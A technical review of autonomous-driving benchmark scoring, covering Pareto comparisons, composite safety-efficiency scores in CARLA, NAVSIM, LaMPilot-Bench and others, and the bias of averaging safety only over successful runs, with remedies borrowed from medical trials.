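| Program | Success rate | Speed score | Dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN with Gemma ratings (averaged) | 98% | 0.34 | no |
| Gemma3-12B driving | 75% | 0.14 | yes |
| DQN with Qwen ratings (centred) | 74% | 0.73 | no |
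| DQN alone | 73% | 0.74 | no |
| DQN with Qwen ratings (averaged) | 54% | 0.79 | no |
| Qwen3-14B driving | 31% | 0.56 | yes |

("Averaged" and "centred" are two ways of adding the ratings to the reward.)

Nine of the 16 programs are on the frontier, so dominance rules out poor choices but doesn't identify a single best program. It does show that Gemma3-12B gained very little safety by driving slowly. The DQN trained with Gemma's ratings was both faster and far less likely to crash.

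Strict dominance doesn't account for chance. The plain DQN doesn't dominate Gemma3-12B because its success rate is 2 points lower, but with 100 runs each, a difference that small could easily be chance. The difference in speed is much larger, and early crashes are unlikely to explain it because both programs crashed about equally often. Most people would reasonably prefer the DQN. Error bars on the plot would show which differences could be due to chance.

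The roundabout results of Fang and colleagues raise the same issue. Their method had an average delay of 21.8 seconds and no collisions, while a rival method, MADQN, had a delay of 20.0 seconds and collisions in 0.2 percent of runs. With 480 runs per method, 0.2 percent is a single collision, so the roundabout results alone are no real evidence that MADQN is less safe. But across the roundabout, merge and intersection tests, MADQN had about nine collisions in 1,440 runs and Fang and colleagues' method had none, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

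In the merging study by Li and colleagues, their program had fewer collisions in medium traffic than PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method (0.5 against 1.8 percent), and merged slightly faster (11.46 against 11.62 seconds). It was safer but slower than a planner that searches a grid of possible paths. In light traffic, that planner merged in 9.93 seconds and collided in 2.7 percent of runs, compared with 10.96 seconds and 0.5 percent for their program.

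A tester can also vary a setting within one program and plot the resulting curve. *Analytical Formulation of Autonomous Vehicle Freeway Merging Control with State-Dependent Discharge Rates* (2025) takes a first step toward this by shifting its controller's goal from low crash risk to low delay. Compared with a car that takes the first acceptable gap, the safety-oriented version reduces delay by 13.7 percent and crash risk by 19.7 percent, while the efficiency-oriented version reduces them by 15.3 and 19.1 percent. These results are so similar that the choice between the two versions hardly matters.

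All the points on a plot should come from the same task and starting cases. Anvar and colleagues put results from two highway tasks and the merge task on one plot, so a point may be higher only because its task was easier. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares individual moments of recorded automated driving on safety, efficiency and interaction with other road users, and reports that only 43 moments, or 0.23 percent, were undominated. It concludes that automated cars rarely do well on all three at once, but a moment in easy traffic can dominate one in heavy traffic even if the car drives equally well in both.

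## Combining safety and efficiency into one score

A composite score fixes the trade-off between safety and speed in advance. Which program ranks first depends partly on how each measure is converted into points and whether those points are added or multiplied.

### Adding and multiplying

The following comparison of two drivers uses the scales from the first worked example, which run from 0 to 5 seconds for the smallest time to collision (TTC) and from 20 to 30 m/s for speed.

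| Driver | Smallest TTC | Speed | Safety points | Speed points | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 2 s | 27 m/s | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Hasty | 1 s | 30 m/s | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

The hasty driver wins when the safety and speed scores are averaged but loses when they are multiplied. Under the average, an extra 2 m/s always makes up for a lost second of TTC, even when little TTC is left. A drop in TTC from 2 seconds to 1 halves the product, and the driver would have to double the speed score to make up for it.

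Many benchmarks multiply by the checks that no amount of speed should offset, such as whether the car crashed, and add up the other terms. *Driving on Registers* (2026) explains that a zero in a multiplied term makes the whole score zero, while added terms allow a compromise between goals such as comfort and progress. Some multipliers can't reach zero, so they can't reduce the whole score to zero.

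### HighwayEnv's merge reward

In the Farama Foundation's code, HighwayEnv's merge reward is a weighted sum:

reward = (0.2 × speed + 0.1 × right lane − 1 × crash − 0.5 × ramp slowdown − 0.05 × lane change + 1.5) / 1.8

Speed runs from 0 at the lowest target speed to 1 at the highest. Right lane, crash and lane change are each 0 or 1. Ramp slowdown is the fraction by which the ramp car is below its own target speed while it is on the stretch beside the main road. Adding 1.5 and dividing by 1.8 converts a range of −1.5 to 0.3 into a range of 0 to 1.

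If the ego vehicle crashes at top speed in the right-hand lane, the terms add up to 0.2 + 0.1 − 1 = −0.7, and the rescaled reward for that step is 0.44. The reward stays above zero because the bottom of the scale represents a crash combined with a stationary ramp car, a slow ego vehicle and the wrong lane. Keeping the ramp car stationary for two seconds deducts as many points as a crash.

This matters little in training, because a program that crashes also loses all its later reward, but it matters a great deal if a tester reports average reward per decision. A car that holds top speed and crashes in its fifth second earns 1 four times and 0.44 once, an average of 0.89. A car that drives the whole way at 20 m/s without crashing also averages 0.89. If the fast car crashes later, its average is higher. Averaging therefore favours fast driving that ends in a crash, unlike adding up the reward,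 which favours slow driving, as described earlier.

### LaMPilot-Bench: how danger becomes points

The weights in Ma, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *LaMPilot*, look cautious. Their benchmark, LaMPilot-Bench, gives language models driving instructions on simulated highways and at intersections, and scores each successful run out of 100:

score = 0.5 × TTC points + 0.3 × steadiness points + 0.2 × time points

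Steadiness points fall as the car's speed varies more, and the benchmark treats them as a second safety measure. Safety therefore has 80 percent of the weight. (Collisions come in later, as a penalty on the average over runs.)

The rule for TTC points undoes most of this caution. A run gets 100 points if its smallest TTC is above 2 seconds. Otherwise it gets 100 minus 1/TTC, so a run whose smallest TTC is 0.1 seconds still gets 90 points.

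| Smallest TTC | TTC points | Loss in overall score |
|---|---|---|
| over 2 s | 100 | 0 |
| 0.5 s | 98 | 1 |
| 0.1 s | 90 | 5 |
| 0.02 s | 50 | 25 |
| 0.01 s | 0 | 50 |

Each second saved out of the 60-second limit adds a third of a point to the score. A driver who cuts the smallest TTC from a comfortable value to 0.5 seconds can therefore keep the same score by finishing 3 seconds sooner. On a linear scale, a TTC of 0.5 seconds would have earned 25 TTC points instead of 98.

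The steadiness term can outweigh the TTC term, so that a proper merge loses more points than a near-collision. Ma and colleagues set the steadiness term's limit empirically and don't state it in the formula. If the limit were 10 m/s, a car that accelerated evenly from 20 to 30 m/s, as a merging car should, would lose about 9 points overall, more than it would lose for coming within a tenth of a second of a collision.

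There is a further problem in how the benchmark calculates TTC:

TTC = −(relative position · relative velocity) / (relative speed)²

This is the time until two points moving at constant velocity are closest to each other, regardless of how close they get. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s and passes a car travelling at 25 m/s in the next lane, 4 metres to the side. When the ego vehicle is 10 metres behind, the formula gives 2 seconds. The value falls to zero as the ego vehicle draws level, although the cars' centres are never less than 4 metres apart. If the benchmark calculates the value 15 times a second, the last reading before the cars are level is at most 0.067 seconds, which scores 85 points or fewer. In about one pass in seven, that reading would be under 0.01 seconds and score zero.

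A real near miss can score higher than a harmless pass. Suppose the ego vehicle closes at 8 m/s on a car in its own lane, with 5 metres between the bumpers, then brakes hard enough to avoid it. The actual TTC at the start is 0.63 seconds. If the formula measures distance between the cars' centres, and each car is 5 metres long, it gives a TTC of 1.25 seconds and a score of 99 points. Harmless passes are common in the benchmark because overtaking is one of its set tasks and accounts for 400 of its 4,900 scenes.

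### CARLA's driving score

CARLA's driving score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by an infraction penalty. It is still a headline measure in recent work such as Schmidt, Fedurko and colleagues (2026), in *Expand-and-Prune*. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* gives the current penalty:

penalty = 1 / (1 + sum of the coefficients of all infractions)

The coefficient is 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.7 for another vehicle, 0.6 for a fixed object, 0.4 for running a red light and 0.25 for running a stop sign.

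The penalty factor never reaches zero, so a collision lowers the score without erasing it. A car that finishes its route after hitting one vehicle scores 100/1.7, or 59. One that finishes after hitting a pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that drives half the route without a fault and then stops.

Suppose a car has driven 80 percent of its route without an infraction and reaches a ramp with heavy traffic. If it stops for good, it scores 80. If it merges, it scores 100 for a clean finish or 59 if it hits one vehicle and then finishes. Merging has the higher expected score as long as the chance of a collision is below 49 percent, though a human driver would wait if the risk were anywhere near that high.

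CARLA's previous scoring formula penalized repeated infractions too heavily. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, it multiplied the score by a separate factor for every infraction, so repeated infractions reduced the score exponentially. CARLA announced a change to the formula for March 2025 because entrants had found that they scored higher by ending a run partway than by trying to finish it.

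For example, suppose a car runs one red light in each tenth of its route, and the old rule multiplies its score by 0.7 for each one.

| Share of route driven | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.0 | 7.1 |
| 30% | 10.3 | 13.6 |
| 50% | 8.4 | 16.7 |
| 100% | 2.8 | 20.0 |

The car scores highest under the old rule if it stops after 30 percent of the route, but under the new rule its score always rises as it continues, as long as infractions occur at a steady rate.

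Version 2.1 also penalises slow driving, with a coefficient of up to 0.4 for each quarter of the route. A car that received the full penalty in all four quarters would have coefficients totalling 1.6 and would score 38 for a complete, collision-free route. That is lower than the 50 for a car that keeps up with traffic and hits a pedestrian.

Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, objected instead that the multiplied penalties spread scores too widely for reliable comparisons between programs. For example, three drives that each cover 90 percent of a route but run zero, one and two red lights score 90, 63 and 44.1. They also found that the heavy penalties encourage excessive caution. Their benchmark uses routes of about 150 metres so that fewer infractions accumulate. Alongside the driving score, it reports a success rate, which counts a route only if the car arrives in time without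 any infraction.

The two measures disagree about which of two programs is better.

| Program | Driving score | Success rate | Success rate in merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 39.4 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| TCP-traj | 36.8 | 26.8% | 24.3% |

A successful route scores 100, so VAD's successes contribute 10 points to its average and its failures contribute the other 29. For TCP-traj, successes contribute 27 points and failures 10. VAD ranks higher, despite completing far fewer routes successfully, because its failed routes average 33 points compared with 14 for TCP-traj. Partial credit is useful while every program performs poorly, since it separates near successes from hopeless attempts. It makes less sense for a merge, because a car that stops most of the way down a ramp leaves its passengers in a dangerous place.

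### NAVSIM's score and the car that stands still

NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recorded real driving, uses the mixed form. A program sees a scene and submits a plan for the next four seconds, which a simulated car then follows without further decisions. The Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS) grades the result. *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (2026) writes it out as:

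PDMS = no at-fault collision × stays on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × TTC + 2 × comfort) / 12

Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues define the parts of the score in *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM*. The collision term is 0 for an at-fault collision with a road user and 0.5 for one with an object such as a traffic cone. The time-to-collision (TTC) term is 1 if TTC stays above 0.9 seconds and 0 otherwise, and the comfort term is also either 1 or 0. Progress is the distance covered divided by the distance that the best safe plan found by a reference planner would cover.

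The extended version (EPDMS), from *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025), adds multipliers for driving direction and traffic lights. It also adds a lane-keeping term and splits comfort into two terms. Each of these three terms has a weight of 2, which brings the total weight to 16.

Consider a car waiting at a roundabout entry when there is a safe gap that it could take.

| What the car does | PDMS | EPDMS |
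|---|---|---|
| Stays at the line | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Enters, but TTC drops below 0.9 s | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Enters safely, covering half the best plan's distance | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Enters and causes a collision | 0 | 0 |

The car that never moves loses only the progress points and keeps 7/12 of the score, or 11/16 in the extended version. The car that enters dangerously loses only the TTC points, which have the same weight, so the two get identical scores. Adding the comfort and lane-keeping terms raised both scores, because neither car loses any of those points.

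Sometimes there is no safe gap and the car should wait. To account for this in NAVSIM, Dauner and colleagues discard low progress scores in cases such as when even the best safe plan would cover less than 5 metres. If the benchmark then drops the progress term or awards it in full, a car that waits correctly can score 1. The score of 0.58 therefore applies when waiting is unnecessary. A penalty is appropriate in that case, but this one is mild for a car that may never go.

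The extended score also doesn't penalise the program for breaking a rule that the human driver in the recording broke in the same scene. The Autoware Foundation's *EPDMS Metrics* describes a version that applies this exemption to progress and TTC as well. In that version, a program gets full progress points wherever the human made no progress, and it isn't penalised for a near miss if the human had one too.

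*Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) reports that, on the harder test set, the benchmark multiplies each scene's score by the average score of simulated follow-up scenes. A car that needlessly stood still throughout would therefore score about 0.69 × 0.69, or 0.47.

For merging, the most serious weakness is that Dauner and colleagues' TTC check ignores predicted collisions with vehicles behind the ego vehicle, and their fault rules don't treat being hit from behind as its fault. A car that pulls out at 20 m/s in front of one doing 30 m/s can pass both safety checks, however hard the driver behind has to brake. Side collisions do count if the ego vehicle is in an intersection or across two lanes, so the score penalizes some bad entries that the simpler fault rule used by Cornelisse and colleagues would not count.

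The all-or-nothing TTC term also makes the score drop sharply below a threshold of 0.9 seconds. A plan with a smallest TTC of 0.8 seconds scores 0.42 points lower than one at 1 second, while plans at 1 second and 10 seconds get the same TTC score. Above the threshold, only progress and comfort separate the plans. Human drivers score 0.949 on NAVSIM's training scenes, with full marks for collisions, road boundaries and TTC, and lose nearly all of the remaining 0.051 on progress. A program can therefore outscore them by driving further in the four seconds, provided that its TTC stays above 0.9 seconds.

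### Where the weights come from

In most of these scores, developers chose the weights by hand, usually with no derivation to check. There is no obvious reason why progress should have a weight of 5 and comfort 2, rather than 4 and 3.

Expert comparison is more systematic. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process, experts compare the measures two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. The method then finds the weights that best fit all the answers. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2023) used this method in *Safe, Efficient, Comfort, and Energy-saving Automated Driving through Roundabout* to grade three programs, each named after its learning method, on 50 test runs apiece in HighwayEnv's roundabout.

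| Measure | Weight | TRPO | PPO | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0.476 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.43 |
| Lane centring | 0.285 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Efficiency | 0.143 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Comfort | 0.063 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Energy use | 0.032 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| **Total** | | **0.827** | **0.777** | **0.661** |

Yuan and colleagues publish every column, so a reader can try other weights. With equal weights, TRPO still scores higher than PPO, 0.851 to 0.838. If comfort's weight rises and the others shrink in proportion, PPO moves ahead once comfort passes about 0.34, more than five times its published weight. At 0.4, PPO leads 0.851 to 0.840. Someone choosing a shuttle for frail passengers might want a weight that high, but for most purposes TRPO's lead doesn't depend on the exact weights.

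The difference between the safety scores of TRPO and PPO may depend on how collisions were converted to points. The formula subtracts the number of collisions per thousand time steps from 1, so two collisions would give 0.73 over about 7,400 steps and 0.68 over 6,250 steps. TRPO and PPO could therefore have had the same number of collisions and scored differently only because one's runs lasted longer. Under this formula, a program can raise its safety score by taking longer, and careful weighting of safety and efficiency does not correct this.

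A measure's influence also depends on how much the programs differ on it. Collision points vary by 0.30 across the three programs, but energy use varies by only 0.011, so even a tenfold increase in the weight of energy use would hardly affect the totals. The weights alone are therefore a poor guide to which measures decided the ranking.

### Bench4Merge: a language model as examiner

People can also rate whole drives, and a tester can then look for a scoring method that matches their ratings. *Bench4Merge* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls the weights in earlier merging studies "highly arbitrary" and replaces them with a language model, DeepSeek-R1. The model receives a written summary of each merge, including the time taken, average speed, jerk, merging point and distances to other cars. The summary also gives guideline values, such as a minimum distance of 6 metres, and states whether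 the passenger is in a hurry or relaxed. The model analyses safety, comfort and efficiency, then gives the merge one mark out of 10.

To check the model's marks, ten experts working in pairs rated 100 merges, 20 per pair. The correlation between the model's marks and each pair's average ranged from 0.81 to 0.99, about as high as the correlation between the two experts in a pair. The model's correlation with one individual expert was only 0.67. The experts saw the same data as the model, along with video, so the agreement is little evidence that the marks reflect dangers missing from both the data and the video. The listed inputs also omit closing speed, which both TTC and required braking depend on.

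The passenger's mood can matter more than the driving. Wang and colleagues varied one merge at a time:

| Merge | Overall | Efficiency only | Comfort only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.83 s, in a hurry | 6.7 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| 7.00 s, in a hurry | 7.2 | 9.3 | 7.5 |
| 8.83 s, relaxed | 7.8 | 6.8 | 7.8 |

Making the merge almost two seconds faster raised the overall score by 0.5. Changing only the word "hurry" to "relax" raised it by 1.1. The mode can reasonably change how much speed counts. But the comfort score also rose when the merge got faster, although the jerk figures stayed the same, so the model doesn't score the three aspects fully independently. A fixed formula would at least have left the comfort score unchanged.

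The benchmark then ranked five planners by their average score over 100 dense-traffic merges each. A planner trained by reinforcement learning came first with 5.55, the runner-up had 5.18, and an imitation-learning planner came last with 3.65. The order at the top is uncertain, because another table in the paper gives the same reinforcement-learning method an average of 4.99 in what appears to be the same setting.

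Judging by that second table, failed merges earn points. In medium-density traffic, the method succeeded 35 percent of the time and averaged 3.48. If failures scored zero, its successful merges would have to average 9.9 out of 10, well above the marks of about 7 in the paper's examples. Because a reader can't tell how many points failures earn, the benchmark's success rate is easier to interpret than its average mark.

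### DriveJudge and rules that don't fit the scene

Even with well-chosen weights, a score applies the same rules to every scene. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) argue in *DriveJudge* that this is the main fault of scores like EPDMS. In one of their examples, EPDMS heavily penalises a car for moving partly into the opposite lane to get around a construction zone, although most people would do the same. An emergency stop similarly loses points for progress and comfort, even when stopping is right.

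On 1,083 short clips that people had labelled as reasonable or unreasonable driving, EPDMS ranked a reasonable clip above an unreasonable one 58 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. On 862 pairs of plans, it scored the plan people preferred higher 56.5 percent of the time. Choosing the plan closer to what the human driver did matched people's preference in 70.5 percent of pairs.

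These figures overstate how bad EPDMS is in ordinary traffic. Sun and colleagues built the set of clips from moments when human drivers had scored poorly on the fixed rules, so it consists largely of cases where the rules and the drivers conflict. They would conflict much less on a quiet merge with a clear gap.

DriveJudge uses a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, to decide which rules apply to the scene. Ordinary code, which is better at measuring than the model, then checks those rules and averages the results with fixed weights. After training on similar material, the larger version ranked clips correctly 79 percent of the time and chose the preferred plan in 83 percent of pairs.

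The published formula includes the collision and road-boundary checks in the weighted average instead of multiplying by them. If the software follows the formula, a plan that causes a collision can keep the points it earned for progress and comfort, and the model could in principle switch off the collision rule. Combining the two designs would avoid both problems. The model would select among the added terms, while collisions would remain a multiplier that it can't disable.

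The choice between the two scores made little difference when Sun and colleagues used both to compare eight planners. Every planner scored higher with DriveJudge (0.88 to 0.92) than with the fixed-rule score (0.82 to 0.87), but the ranking was the same except that two adjacent planners, separated by 0.001, swapped places. A fixed-rule score can be badly wrong about an unusual manoeuvre and still rank planners much as a more flexible score would, as long as the test consists mostly of ordinary driving.

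## What happens when safety is averaged only over successful runs

A composite score is for one run. To score a driver, a tester has to average over many runs and decide how to treat the failed ones. Some papers leave them out and report a *success-only average*, which averages a measure over successful runs only. A driver that crashes often can then look safer than one that never crashes.

### How leaving out crashes raises the average

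Suppose two drivers face the same 100 merges, 60 of them easy and 40 hard. The table shows each driver's minimum time to collision (TTC).

| Driver | 60 easy merges | 40 hard merges | Success rate | Success-only average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 s | crash | 60% | 4.0 s |
| B | 4 s | 1.5 s | 100% | 3.0 s |

B does as well as A in every easy merge and better in every hard one. A still gets the higher average safety score, because the average includes B's 40 worst runs but leaves out A's, which failed.

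In statistical terms, the success-only average is a conditional mean, E[M | S = 1]. Here M is the minimum TTC, and S is 1 for a successful run and 0 for a failed one. If the tester also gives failed runs a value of M, the success-only average differs from the average over all runs, E[M], by a simple term:

E[M | S = 1] = E[M] + Cov(M, S) / P(S = 1)

The covariance, Cov(M, S), is positive when successful runs tend to have wider margins than failed ones. If A's crashes count as 0 seconds, its average over all runs is 2.4 seconds, the covariance is 0.96 and the success rate is 0.6. Leaving out the crashes therefore raises A's average by 0.96/0.6 = 1.6 seconds. B has no failed runs, so its average stays at 3.0 seconds.

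The average also rises as a driver gets worse. Each row below describes a version of B that crashes in some of the hard merges and otherwise drives as before.

| Crashes in hard merges | Success rate | Success-only average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 40 | 100% | 3.0 s |
| 10 of 40 | 90% | 3.2 s |
| 20 of 40 | 80% | 3.4 s |
| 30 of 40 | 70% | 3.6 s |
| 40 of 40 | 60% | 4.0 s |

Because safety is averaged only over successful runs, every crash removes a below-average run from the score. A developer who tuned a program to raise this score would end up favouring versions that turn near misses into crashes.

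Averaging only over successful runs can also make a program look less safe than it is. If a program fails by waiting until time runs out, its failed runs may have very wide margins, and leaving them out lowers its average. If failures are unrelated to how tight the traffic is, there may be no bias. But in merges and roundabouts, traffic that leaves little room tends to cause both near misses and crashes, so success-only averages will usually make a program that crashes more look safer than it is.

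### KoMA: marks for the merges that worked

*KoMA* (Jiang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions of a language-model driver using averages over successful runs only. In the KoMA system, GPT-4 drives several cars in HighwayEnv. The cars share a memory of earlier driving decisions, and GPT-4 sets a goal and makes a plan before it picks each action.

The main test is a merge from a 120-metre ramp onto a two-lane road. One GPT-4 car starts on the ramp and another on the main road, among five background cars, all at 20 to 25 m/s. The model chooses an action twice a second, and each decision gets two marks out of 10:

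- The safety mark is 10 if TTC is above 3 seconds and 0 if it is below 1.5. In between it rises linearly, so a TTC of 2 seconds earns 3.3.
- The efficiency mark compares the car's speed with the average speed of the vehicles around it. According to the paper's text, a car that matches or exceeds the average gets 10 and a slower car gets a proportionate share. The printed formula instead gives 10 to a car above the average and 0 to any other. A car doing 24 m/s in traffic averaging 25 would get 9.6 by the text and 0 by the formula.

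Training also uses these marks. After each scenario, GPT-4 reviews the decisions with low marks and stores corrected versions in the shared memory.

A test scenario fails if there is a collision or the ramp car doesn't merge in time. Jiang and colleagues used 20 fixed scenarios to compare KoMA with a version that lacks the planning steps. They label that version DiLu, after an earlier system.

| Rounds of training | KoMA | Without planning steps |
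|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 40% |
| 20 | 50% | 50% |
| 40 | 70% | 50% |

The paper then compares the average safety and efficiency scores after 40 rounds, using only the successful scenarios. KoMA scores better on both, and the paper concludes that KoMA completes the scenarios more safely and efficiently.

With 20 scenarios, those averages cover 14 merges for KoMA and 10 for the other version. If both drove the same 20, they both succeeded in 4 to 10 of them, so KoMA completed at least 4 merges that the other version failed. If those merges were harder than average, the comparison was unfair to KoMA, and its higher safety score is more impressive than it looks. Readers can't check this without results for each scenario. The 20-point difference in success rates is also uncertain, since it is well within the 30-point margin of error for samples this small.

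The marks also exclude the 6 scenarios that KoMA failed. The success rate doesn't separate collisions from late merges, so any number of the 6 could have been crashes. Near misses within successful runs may also barely affect the marks. A 10-second merge has 20 decisions, and if the paper averages the marks over decisions, one decision with a TTC under 1.5 seconds lowers a perfect safety mark only to 9.5.

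For the roundabout, Jiang and colleagues report only success rates. A single GPT-4 car enters from the south and has to leave by the east exit in time and without a collision, while four background cars from the west head for the same exit. The GPT-4 car succeeded in 60 percent of runs without memory and in 80 percent with the memory from the merge training. They suggest that the task is easier than the merge because there is only one GPT-4 car and it doesn't need to change lanes before entering. The success rates don't measure how close the completed runs came to a collision.

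### LaMPilot-Bench: cautious because it did so little

LaMPilot-Bench, the driving-instruction benchmark whose TTC formula is examined in the previous section, also publishes averages taken only over successful runs. Its results come from 2023 language models, which are long out of date, but they show clearly what such averages can hide.

| Driver | Completed | Collisions | TTC score | Driving score |
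|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based driver | 20.4% | 0% | 92.8 | 17.3 |
| Llama 2, no examples | 20.4% | 0% | 92.8 | 17.3 |
| Llama 2, three examples | 63.3% | 1.0% | 68.3 | 39.6 |
| GPT-4, human feedback | 92.7% | 0.9% | 67.6 | 64.0 |
| Human | 98.0% | 0% | 93.4 | 84.6 |

The rule-based driver adjusts its speed to the car ahead but does not respond to instructions, so it completes a task only when ordinary driving happens to satisfy the instruction. Its TTC score suggests that it is nearly as safe as the human and far safer than GPT-4, but that score covers only the fifth of the tasks that it completed.

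Ma and colleagues avoid ranking drivers this way by calculating an overall driving score:

driving score = success rate × average score of successful runs − 500 × collision rate

Multiplying by the success rate has the same effect as giving every failed run a zero. For the rule-based driver, the average score of successful runs is 0.5 × 92.8 + 0.3 × 80.9 + 0.2 × 71.0 = 84.9, where the last two figures are its scores for steadiness and time. Multiplied by 0.204, that gives the published 17.3, which confirms that the separate columns cover successful runs only. GPT-4 averages 70.8 on its successful runs, so the multiplication reverses the order of the two. (By the same formula GPT-4 should have a driving score of about 61 instead of 64.0, and the human 87 instead of 84.6. Neither discrepancy changes the ranking in the table.)

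Llama 2 shows the pattern within a single model. When Ma and colleagues added three examples to its instructions, it completed three times as many tasks and its TTC score fell from 92.8 to 68.3. With human feedback instead of the examples, its completion rate fell to 32.7 percent and its TTC score rose to 83.9. Across all 15 combinations of language model and method in the paper, the correlation between completion rate and TTC score is −0.84.

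Part of the gap in safety scores may be real, since a car that attempts more manoeuvres can get into more risky situations. The human's results show that a driver can complete nearly every task without giving up safety margin. But the mix of tasks could also explain much of the gap. If GPT-4 scored 92.8 on the one-fifth of tasks that the rule-based driver could complete, an average of about 60 on its other completed tasks would produce its overall 67.6. The published averages are therefore compatible with GPT-4 being just as safe as the rule-based driver on every task that both completed.

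The 500-point penalty for one collision cancels the points from about seven successful runs of 70 points each. The crashed run also earns nothing, so a crash in place of a success lowers the total by 570 points. Bench2Drive's driving score also averages over all routes, as *SafeDrive* (2026) explains, but its penalty for hitting a vehicle is smaller. It multiplies the score by 0.6, so a car that hits a vehicle and still finishes its route loses 40 points out of 100.

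The penalty has a large effect on the ranking. Without examples, GPT-4 completed 72.4 percent of tasks and collided in 4.1 percent, for a driving score of 28.5. ChatGPT completed only 40.8 percent and collided in 1.0 percent, for a score of 27.8. These percentages are consistent with 98 test cases, which would mean GPT-4 completed 31 more tasks than ChatGPT but lost nearly all the benefit to three more collisions. Each collision moves the score by about 5 points, which makes it noisy. GPT-4's published lead over GPT-4 Turbo with human feedback, 64.0 to 60.5, is smaller than the effect of one collision.

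Even so, the penalty isn't strict by the standards of real driving. A program that completed 95 percent of its tasks at 70 points each and crashed in the other 5 percent would score 41.5, more than twice the score of the rule-based driver that never crashed. *LLM4AD*, a later review that reprints these results, calls any persistent collision rate unacceptable for deployment.

### When a success-only average is useful

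Some measures don't exist for a failed run. A car that crashes on the ramp has no merging speed or completion time. Medical statisticians call such outcomes *truncated by death*, because a patient who dies before the end of a trial has no quality of life to measure at that point. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) distinguishes this from censoring, in which the outcome exists but nobody recorded it. For example, if a tester stops the recording while a car is still on the ramp, its completion time is censored.

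Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Synergistic Simplex* when they tested two safety systems that can override a learned driver. They ran each system ten times in CARLA, in a scenario where the learned driver failed to detect an obstacle in the next lane. The older system often braked to a full stop, which ended the run. The newer one identified which lane the obstacle was in and usually only eased off the throttle.

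| Safety system | Completed | Average time of completed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 10% | 15.30 s |
| Newer | 70% | 15.14 s |

The systems' times are almost the same, but the older system's "average" is a single run. The newer system's real advantage is that it finished seven runs instead of one. Bansal and colleagues state in the table's caption that the times cover only completed runs, and they print the completion rate beside the times, so a careful reader won't be misled. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, no run finished, so the table gives no time.

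Success-only averages also describe how a driver behaves on ordinary trips. Passengers may want to know how close a car usually gets to other vehicles when a drive goes well, and they couldn't learn this from an average that includes crashes. *Treatment estimands in clinical trials of patients hospitalised for COVID-19* similarly points out that even if a treatment saves lives, the number of days patients spend in intensive care still matters for planning.

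The bias is small if nearly every run succeeds. On a TTC scale from 0 to 10 seconds, leaving out the failed runs can change the average by at most 0.1 seconds if 99 percent of runs succeed, but by up to 4 seconds if 60 percent do. In LaMPilot-Bench, the human succeeded in 98 percent of runs and GPT-4 in 93 percent, so comparing them is much fairer than comparing GPT-4 with the rule-based driver. The human's TTC score of 93.4 and GPT-4's 67.6 suggest that GPT-4 usually left less room.

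At lower success rates, the failures need their own column, like the one for collisions in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*.

### Remedies from medical trials

Comparing only surviving patients can mislead for the same reason as comparing only completed merges. *Analysis of randomised trials with long-term follow-up* describes a hypothetical trial of knee surgery that measures pain after 12 months, in which surgery raises the risk of death. If frail patients are more likely both to die and to be in pain, the surgery group's survivors will be less frail on average, and surgery will seem to relieve pain better than it does. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* uses age as its example of a factor that affects both survival and quality of life. In driving tests, the difficulty of the scenario similarly affects both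 whether the vehicle completes the merge and how safely it drives.

There are several ways to deal with the problem, and they give different results for drivers A and B.

| Method | Driver A | Driver B |
|---|---|---|
| Success-only average | 4.0 s | 3.0 s |
| Score each crash as 0 s | 2.4 s | 3.0 s |
| Use readings up to impact, one per second | about 2.6 s | 3.0 s |
| Compare merges that both completed | 4.0 s | 4.0 s |
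| Count crashes as events | 40% | 0% |
| Bound the average where both would succeed | 4.0 s | 2.3 to 4.0 s |

*Prioritizing attributes of approaches to analyzing patient-centered outcomes* mentions another option, which is to estimate what would have happened if every patient had survived. For A, this would mean estimating what its minimum TTC in the hard merges would have been if it hadn't crashed. That estimate depends entirely on how one imagines A avoiding the crash, so it is of little use for judging how A drives.

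### Scoring a crash as the worst value

The simplest remedy is to give every crashed run the worst possible value. *The estimands framework*, a guide to defining what a trial measures, calls this a composite strategy and gives the example of a COVID-19 trial that counts days on a ventilator. Patients who die early may spend fewer days on one, so dying would look like a good result unless it were given a poor value. Similarly, a car that crashes early in a merge may record less delay than one that completes it.

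With crashes scored as 0 seconds, A's average falls to 2.4 seconds and B moves ahead. B stays ahead for any crash score below 1.5 seconds.

But counting a crash as zero seconds doesn't always penalize it enough. Driver C keeps a 4-second margin in 80 of the merges and crashes in the other 20, all of them hard. It averages 3.2 seconds, better than B's 3.0, although B never crashes. Widening a margin from 1.5 to 4 seconds adds 2.5 seconds to a merge's score, while replacing a crash with a 1.5-second margin adds only 1.5. B would score higher than C if a crash counted as less than −1 second. Capping TTC at 2 seconds would also work, because margin beyond that would add nothing. B would then average 1.8 seconds and C 1.6.

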